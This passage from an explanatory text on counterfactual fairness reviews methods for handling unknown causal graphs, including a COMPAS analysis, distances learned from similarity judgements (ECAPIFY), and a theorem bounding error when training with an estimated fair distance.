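An auditor may not know the causal graph, and ten features allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Valério and colleagues repeatedly resample the data and run an algorithm that looks for graphs compatible with each sample. They fit linear equations to every graph it finds, compute each person's counterfactual twins under each graph and report how much the results vary. The auditor can forbid some arrows or specify that some features come before others. The method assumes no hidden variables.

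The test used 1,000 simulated people, each with a protected attribute A and two other features. The table shows what share of the people who got a negative prediction from a logistic regression would have got a positive one if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| Restrictions on the graph | Average share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–60% |
| A comes before the other features | 58% | 50–67% |
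| A doesn't directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0–7% |

The last two ranges are both fairly narrow, but they don't overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong. A narrow range shows only that the permitted graphs give similar results, and all of them could still be wrong.

Valério and colleagues also trained classifiers on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. They required race, age and sex to come before the criminal record. Of the white defendants whom a logistic regression predicted wouldn't reoffend, 26.5% would have been predicted to reoffend had they been African-American, with a range of 24.5% to 29.1%. For a gradient-boosted classifier, the figure was 28.8%, and both ends of the range rounded to that number.

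Valério and colleagues and Rho and colleagues study different classifiers, and their results also rest on opposite causal assumptions. Valério and colleagues let race affect the criminal record and rule out hidden common causes. In the graph that Rho and colleagues use, race affects neither the record nor the score, and hidden causes explain the association. Someone who thinks that biased policing gives African-American people longer records would reject Rho and colleagues' graph. Neither range accounts for this disagreement. Valério and colleagues' range also leaves out errors from modelling conviction counts with linear equations.

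A classifier can sometimes be counterfactually fair even when the directions of some causal arrows are unknown. According to Valério and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues showed in 2022 how to select features that the protected attribute doesn't affect in such cases. A classifier that uses only these features is counterfactually fair whichever way the uncertain arrows point.

### Learning the distance from judgements

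Ehyaei and colleagues avoid estimating causal equations by training a neural network to reproduce judgements about how similar people are. The network turns each person's features into a list of numbers, which is used in place of their unprotected noise terms. The distance between two people's lists is an estimate of the causal fair distance between them.

In the tests on Adult with a radius of 0.1, the root-mean-square error in the learned distance was 0.044 when the network learned from exact distances and 0.134, which is larger than the radius, when it learned from yes-or-no labels. The larger error is partly because yes-or-no labels don't fix the scale of a distance, but it would be risky to use the distance learned from them at any other radius.

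ECAPIFY uses the learned distance to train a classifier. It estimates a person's twins from the distance, then applies penalties like those in CAPIFY, the training method that uses known causal equations. ECAPIFY has no equations for converting changes in noise into changes in features, so it makes small changes directly to the recorded features around each estimated twin. The neighbourhood therefore leaves out some of the causal effects of those changes. For example, a small improvement in education no longer brings the income that would follow from it.

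In tests at a radius of 0.01, ECAPIFY reduced the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY did and more than ordinary or adversarial training, while keeping high accuracy. However, the judgements again came from the same causal models that the researchers used to measure fairness.

ECAPIFY's success is consistent with the result that twins can't be learned from data, because the judgements add information that the data lack. Somebody has to judge whether (1, 0, 0) is closer to (0, 0, 0) or to (0, 0, N). If they guess, the learned distance will reproduce the guess.

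### How much more data can help

In their work on distributionally robust optimisation, Ehyaei and colleagues prove what happens when a lender trains with an estimated distance. The theorem compares two classifiers by their worst-case loss under the true distance: the one the lender trains on n people, and the best one available. When the budget limits the average distance that people move, the gap is at most

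(c₀ + c₁ + c₃√log(2/α)) / √n + c₂ / n^η

with probability at least 1 − 2α. The first part comes from having a limited sample of people, and the second from errors in the distance.

The theorem assumes additive noise, no hidden common causes, a limited range for the features, and a bounded loss that doesn't change too fast as the features change. Its most important assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the estimated distance between any two people is wrong by at most M / n^η, for some constants M and η > 0. So the error has to shrink towards zero as n grows for every pair at once, including pairs of people unlike anyone in the data.

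A correctly specified linear model with bounded features can meet this condition with η = 1/2, because the errors in its coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the second part of the bound then takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times as much when η = 1/4.

The constants are large. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and no two people are more than 1 apart, c₁ is 96. For a dataset the size of Adult, with 48,842 people, c₁/√n is 0.43, compared with a logistic loss of 0.69 for predicting a 50% chance for everyone. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 92 million people. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error shrinks as the dataset grows than for certifying a particular lender's classifier.

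The error in the distance must also be small compared with the budget. If the budget is 0.05 but the estimated distance wrongly places every pair of twins 0.1 apart, the imagined adversary can move only half the population to their twins. Training will then underestimate the harm from treating twins differently.

If the lender chooses the wrong one of two models that fit the data equally well, its error doesn't shrink as it collects more data, so the theorem's assumption fails. The extra data only makes the lender's estimate of the wrong distance more precise.
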